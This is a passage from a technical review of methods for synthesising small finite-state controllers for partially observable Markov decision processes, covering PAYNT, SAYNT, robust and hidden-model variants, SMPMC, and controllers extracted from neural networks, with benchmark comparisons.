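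The new node creates duplicate controllers. A controller that goes right in n0 and left in n1 behaves the same as one with the two nodes swapped. Symmetry reduction removes these duplicates by taking "left" away from n0 and "right" away from n1. This also forces the MDP's policy to use the memory to tell the two places apart, which makes the policy less inconsistent. The swap is harmless only if the controller can start in either node or set its memory beforehand. In the toy model, the agent starts in n0 and has to play action a immediately, so n0 must keep a.

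In the second round, still no controller is certain to arrive, and z4 also gets a second node, with "down" removed from one node and "up" from the other. The third round finds a controller that needs about 7.17 steps on average, and more memory cannot lower that average. The final family has about 5.3 million controllers, less than a ten-thousandth of the full two-node family.

On another maze, the loop without symmetry reduction kept adding nodes to the same observation and never found the best controller.

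### When the search proves optimality

If PAYNT searches a family to the end using complete refinement and complete counterexamples, the controller it returns is the best in that family. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved this for the hybrid method in 2025. If such a search finds no controller, none in the family meets the specification.

They demonstrated both kinds of result on a maze with traps and two extra constraints on which cells the robot visits. Within a second, PAYNT proved that no controller with one or two nodes meets the constraints. In 42 seconds, it found the best three-node controller, which reaches the goal with probability 0.943. After two and a half minutes, it had proved that none of the 410 billion three-node candidates is better. With four nodes, it found a controller with probability 0.946, but after half an hour it had covered only 8% of the 1.8 · 10¹⁶ candidates,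 so a better one may exist.

Accepting a small, bounded loss in quality can save most of the search time. For a larger power manager with 43 million designs, finding the optimum took about 6.5 hours, while finding a design guaranteed to be within 0.2% of it took 7 minutes.

Sometimes a search proves that the controller it found is optimal among controllers of any size, not just within its family. On a small grid with obstacles, the 2022 method found a controller whose value equalled the bound from the MDP without symmetry reduction. That bound holds for controllers of any size because the agent in that MDP sees everything.

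But the default settings in 2022 did not guarantee the best controller, because they used two shortcuts that can discard it. One, incomplete refinement, fixes every choice on which the MDP's policy is consistent, and where the policy is inconsistent, it keeps only the options that the policy used. In the two-node toy search, this could drop the third part of the split, which contains every perfect controller. The other shortcut, for counterexamples, treats some relevant holes as irrelevant and so rules out more candidates than the counterexample justifies.

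The other shortcut is repeated symmetry reduction. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider it safe the first time memory is added, but later reductions can interfere with earlier ones through the memory updates. On a refuelling problem, the default settings reached a success probability of 0.63 after adding eight nodes, while an incomplete search of ordinary two-node controllers reached 0.67.

Incomplete search was still essential on large models. On the drone problems, which have hundreds of observations, complete search failed to find a good controller. Incomplete search missed a better controller in only one observed case, a slippery grid where it reached 0.92 and complete search reached 0.93. Storm still checks any controller PAYNT returns, so the shortcuts remove only the proof that no better controller exists.

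## How good are the controllers, and do they hold up when the model is uncertain?

PAYNT can prove that a controller is the best of its size, but usually not that a larger or randomised one would do no better. Comparisons with other planners give some idea of how much performance is lost by limiting the controller's size and ruling out randomisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues published the first of these comparisons in 2022, in the POMDP paper they wrote with Junges.

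### Integer programming and belief exploration

An integer program encodes a controller's choices and their consequences as linear constraints, which a general-purpose solver then solves. On Hallway, a navigation problem with 61 states, a 2015 integer program took 3,345 seconds to find a controller with 14 added memory nodes that reaches the target in about 15.1 steps on average. An incomplete search of three-node controllers in PAYNT took 156 seconds to find one that needs 14.9 steps. With its default settings, PAYNT took less than a second to find a controller that needs about 16 steps.

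Andriushchenko and colleagues caution that these values are not exactly comparable. They translated the model by hand, and the integer program maximised discounted reward. Its controller scored 0.46 with a discount factor of 0.95, which converts to 15.1 steps because 0.95¹⁵·¹ is about 0.46. This conversion is exact only if every run takes equally long. Otherwise the true average is higher, so the conversion may understate PAYNT's small lead, although the integer program was not designed to minimise steps. The difference in speed is the more reliable result. On a small grid with an added constraint, PAYNT took less than a second to find a controller that matched the cost of 3.43 achieved by another integer program, and after 389 seconds it had found one with a cost of 3.29.

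Storm and PRISM analyze POMDPs using the belief MDP, whose states are the agent's possible beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so this MDP has no hidden states and standard algorithms apply. But the belief MDP is often infinite, so the tools can build only part of it.

On Drone 4-2, which has 1,226 states, Storm's best controller reached the goal with probability 0.92 and took 1,902 seconds to find. PAYNT found a memoryless controller with probability 0.93 after 3 seconds, and one with two added nodes and probability 0.97 after 611 seconds. The known upper bound is 0.98, so small controllers are nearly optimal on this problem. Storm did better on Rocks 12, which has 6,553 states and 1,645 observations. It found a policy with a cost of 20 in 230 seconds, while PAYNT got stuck at a cost of 42. PRISM ran out of time or memory on both problems.

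PAYNT could find a good controller for Rocks 12. When the researchers later gave it the policy that Storm had found, it took only a second to find a controller with the same cost of 20.

### Combining the two searches

Andriushchenko and colleagues, again including Junges, presented SAYNT in *Search and Explore*. SAYNT makes this exchange of information systematic and two-way.

Storm explores beliefs up to some limit and then needs a value for the beliefs just beyond it. SAYNT takes that value from PAYNT's current controller. Let p(s, n) be the probability that this controller reaches the goal from state s and node n. From a belief b, it can then achieve

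V(b) = maxₙ Σₛ b(s) · p(s, n),

by starting in whichever node n gives the highest value. The estimate is never too high, because the controller really does achieve it.

In the slippery toy model, the agent can have infinitely many beliefs, but exploration can stop after one step. After the first a, the agent is in s1 with probability 0.9 and in s0 with probability 0.1. The controller "always b" is certain to succeed from s1 and to fail from s0, so its value at this belief is 0.9, the best that any policy can do. With "always a" as the fallback, the value would be 0, and Storm would have to explore further.

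Storm's result becomes a finite-state controller with one node for each explored belief, plus the nodes of PAYNT's controller. When the agent reaches a belief that Storm did not explore, it follows PAYNT's controller from then on.

In the other direction, SAYNT records which actions Storm's policy uses under each observation. PAYNT first searches only the controllers that use those actions, then all the others. The record also shows where to add memory. If Storm's policy takes three different actions under the same observation, a deterministic controller needs three nodes there to reproduce them. In one small example with about 20 billion candidates, PAYNT found the best three-node controller after 105 model-checking queries on its own and after 23 with Storm's policy as a guide.

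Lanes+ is a synthetic problem that combines features that are hard for each tool. Within 15 minutes, Storm alone reached an expected cost of 18,870 and PAYNT alone 8,223. Passing PAYNT's controller to Storm once brought the cost down to 6,471, and the full SAYNT loop reached 4,805, which is optimal. The gains on other benchmarks ranged from negligible to over 40%. On Refuel-20, SAYNT raised the success probability from Storm's 0.15 to 0.24, but the known upper bound is 0.99, so it is unclear how close 0.24 is to optimal. SAYNT also needed a quarter to a third of Storm's memory.

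The method returns two controllers, a smaller one from PAYNT and a larger one built from beliefs. On Drone-8-2, the larger controller succeeds with probability 0.96 and the smaller one with probability 0.90. The smaller one has about 6,400 table entries. *Search and Explore* gives the size of the larger one as 237,000 in one table and 140,000 in another, so it is at least 20 times as big. The difference in performance varies a lot between problems. On a database-query problem, the controller with 26 entries achieved a reward of 509, compared with 511 for the one with 7,700 entries. On Lanes+, the smaller controller's cost is 37% higher than the larger one's.

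These results are for undiscounted goals. In a preliminary test with common discount factors, SARSOP, a well-known belief-based planner, beat SAYNT on most benchmarks. SAYNT has no special support for discounting and solves a harder problem. But it did better than SARSOP on models with many reachable beliefs and discount factors very close to 1, where SARSOP typically failed to improve on its starting values.

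### Shrinking a policy instead of searching for one

In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) objected that PAYNT's exhaustive search takes an extreme amount of computation and does not scale when a good policy needs a larger controller. They instead use Storm to compute a large policy quickly, then learn a small automaton that behaves the same way. Alexander Bork had worked on SAYNT, but Junges is not an author of this paper.

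The learning algorithm is a variant of L*, a classic method for reconstructing an automaton by querying it. The algorithm looks up which action the policy takes after various sequences of observations and builds a candidate controller from the results. It then compares the candidate with the policy, adds any sequence on which they differ to its table, and repeats the process until they agree. Any action is acceptable after a sequence that can never occur, so the algorithm can choose actions that let it merge nodes.

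Storm's policy is also unreliable beyond its exploration limit. The learner can ignore the policy there and either copy what the controller does elsewhere under the same observation or choose whatever makes the controller smallest. The resulting controller sometimes outperforms Storm's policy. On one problem designed to be hard for Storm, a controller with a single node reduced the cost from 3,009 to 98.

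Bork and colleagues judged that their method had the advantage over PAYNT on 19 benchmarks and PAYNT was better on 3, with neither clearly ahead on 7. PAYNT timed out after an hour on 7 of those 19. But the learned controller depends on the policy it starts from. On 4x5x2-95, a benchmark with 79 states, learning took less than a second and gave a reward of 1.29, while PAYNT reached 2.02 after 47 minutes.

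Bork and colleagues did not test SAYNT, although both papers use many of the same models. On Refuel-20, their learned controller has three nodes, took 74 seconds to produce and succeeds with probability 0.23. SAYNT reached 0.24 with a much larger controller, in 386 seconds on a different machine. On 4x5x2-95, SAYNT reached 2.08 in 71 seconds, far above the learned controller's 1.29. The objection is therefore stronger against PAYNT alone than against the combined method. Bork and colleagues suggested adding their learning step to SAYNT.

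### One controller for many possible models

All these comparisons assume the model's probabilities are correct. If the toy model's slip probability could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, the two-node controller would guarantee a success probability of only 0.8.

An uncertain POMDP has a set of possible values for its transition probabilities, and a robust controller must meet the specification for all of them. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) computed robust policies and proposed adding memory by building it into the state space, as Junges and colleagues had done in 2018. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen, Junges and colleagues, 2020) then produced robust controllers with memory by solving a sequence of convex problems.

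Methods for uncertain POMDPs usually assume that the worst-case probabilities can change at every step, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose one of two doors is jammed and the agent doesn't know which. Trying the left door and then the right one always works if the same door stays jammed, but no fixed sequence is sure to succeed if the jam can move between attempts.

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, assume that the environment stays the same throughout a run. Junges is a co-author. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. One of them is the real one, but the agent is not told which. The value of a controller is its value in the worst of these models, so the aim is to find a controller π that maximises

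minᵢ J(π, i),

where J(π, i) is the expected reward of π in model i.

In their example, an agent has to cross a small grid in a strong wind, with an obstacle in one of three places. They computed a two-node controller for each place. Each controller does well when the obstacle is in that place, but hits it at least once per run on average when it is in at least one of the others. With a robust two-node controller, the agent uses memory to work out where the obstacle is. Its expected penalty is then equivalent to hitting the obstacle once in at most 2% of runs, wherever the obstacle is.

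The algorithm, RFPG, alternates between two steps. The first finds the model on which the current controller performs worst. PAYNT does this with the abstraction it otherwise uses to search a family of controllers, but here the controller is fixed and the family consists of models. Many models behave identically in most states, so one MDP can represent them all compactly.

The second step adjusts the controller's probabilities along the gradient to improve its performance on that model. After ten adjustments, PAYNT searches for the worst model again. A change that helps in one model may hurt in another, so RFPG keeps the best controller found so far.

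Galesloot and colleagues tested RFPG on six sets of models, each containing between 81 and about 131,000 models. The full sets were too large for the rival methods, so the researchers ran those on ten randomly chosen models, with an hour to find a controller. One method solved each model separately and kept the controller with the best worst-case performance. The other merged the ten models into one POMDP that starts in a random model. The researchers then evaluated every controller on the full set.

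RFPG's lead was largest on the three biggest sets. On an obstacle course with about 12,000 models, its worst-case reward was −206, against −230 for the best rival and −284 for the best controller SAYNT found for a single model. On the set with 131,000 models, the best rival achieved 64% of RFPG's value. On a smaller set, a network problem with 140 models, SAYNT on the merged model did 7% better than RFPG. On another with 1,600 models, RFPG did 23% better within the hour when it trained on ten models than when it trained on all of them.

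Merging the models optimises the average rather than the worst case. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that a controller can do well on average and still behave poorly in one of the candidate models. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) instead let an opponent choose the agent's initial belief from a set. They showed that this covers the problem with several models and developed exact and approximate algorithms for it. Junges is not an author of that paper.

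RFPG's controllers have a proven worst-case value, but like other gradient methods, RFPG can get stuck at a local optimum. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) makes this objection to randomised finite-state controllers in general. But randomisation gains a new advantage when one controller has to work in several models. If the agent at the two doors has only one attempt, any deterministic choice fails in one of the two models, while tossing a coin succeeds half the time in both.

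### Robust controllers by logical search

SMPMC, which Junges developed with Heck and colleagues, can also search for robust deterministic controllers or prove that none of a given form exists. Its logic solver proposes a controller, and SMPMC then looks for a model in which that controller misses the threshold. If it finds one, it rules out the controller, and possibly others, and the solver proposes a new one. If no such model exists, the controller is robust.

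On 82 robust synthesis problems, SMPMC and an extended version of PAYNT each solved 43 within half an hour. Each solved 16 that the other did not, so using both would have solved at least 59. SMPMC was generally faster on the problems that both solved.

SMPMC can also require the controller to be a small decision tree. No existing tool could handle this together with robustness, so Heck and colleagues compared SMPMC with a direct encoding of the whole problem for a logic solver. SMPMC solved 77 of 112 such problems, while the direct encoding solved 24. In one problem, an agent that knows its own position has to collect four rocks from a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are. An earlier algorithm had failed to find a single policy that works for every arrangement of the rocks. SMPMC found one with a five-node tree and proved that no smaller tree works. The agent slips to the left of its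 direction of travel 10% of the time, and the policy uses these slips to make it spiral through the grid until it has visited every cell.

### Extracting controllers from neural networks

Large state spaces remain a problem for all these methods. The *PAYNT* slides, by Macák, Andriushchenko and colleagues including Junges, listed combining reinforcement learning with PAYNT as a goal for future work. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues built such a combination, called Lexpop, in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Junges is not an author, but Milan Češka is, and Lexpop relies on Storm and PAYNT.

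Lexpop first trains a recurrent neural network, which has memory, on simulated runs of the POMDP. Computing the exact value of such a network is generally intractable, so Lexpop records the network's behaviour and trains a second network to imitate it, with a bottleneck that allows only a fixed number of memory states. Lexpop extracts a finite-state controller directly from this second network, and Storm computes the controller's exact value. Alternatively, Lexpop can learn an automaton from the recorded runs.

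Hudák and colleagues gave SAYNT and Lexpop about 30 minutes per problem. The table shows some of the results for the three-node controllers that Lexpop extracted through the bottleneck. Higher values are better in every row.

| Model | States | SAYNT | Neural network (estimate) | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −48.7 |
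| Network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.1 | −12.6 | −12.7 |
| Intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

SAYNT was clearly better on Rocks-16, where it benefited from full knowledge of the model, but it fell behind on the large problems. There it relied mainly on its first memoryless controller and hardly improved on it. Small controllers were evidently good enough for these problems, but SAYNT could not find them in time.

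For hidden-model POMDPs, Lexpop uses PAYNT to find the worst model for each extracted controller, then adds that model to its training set. The comparison with RFPG followed the same pattern. RFPG was slightly better on two small problems, with 86 and 380 states. On a drone problem with 44,000 states and 3,200 models, Lexpop guaranteed a success probability of 0.59 on average, and RFPG only 0.01. The researchers had to limit RFPG to one node there because computing gradients over so many states was too slow. They also left out the set of 131,000 models on which RFPG had done so well against its earlier rivals, because the observations in that set lacked the features that Lexpop's networks use.

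Extracting a controller from a neural network loses more performance when the one controller has to work for many models. On a problem with 45,000 states and 7,056 models, the gap between the neural network and the extracted controller widened during training. When Hudák and colleagues removed the bottleneck that limits the imitating network's memory, that network kept up with the original, which suggests that the memory limit caused the gap.
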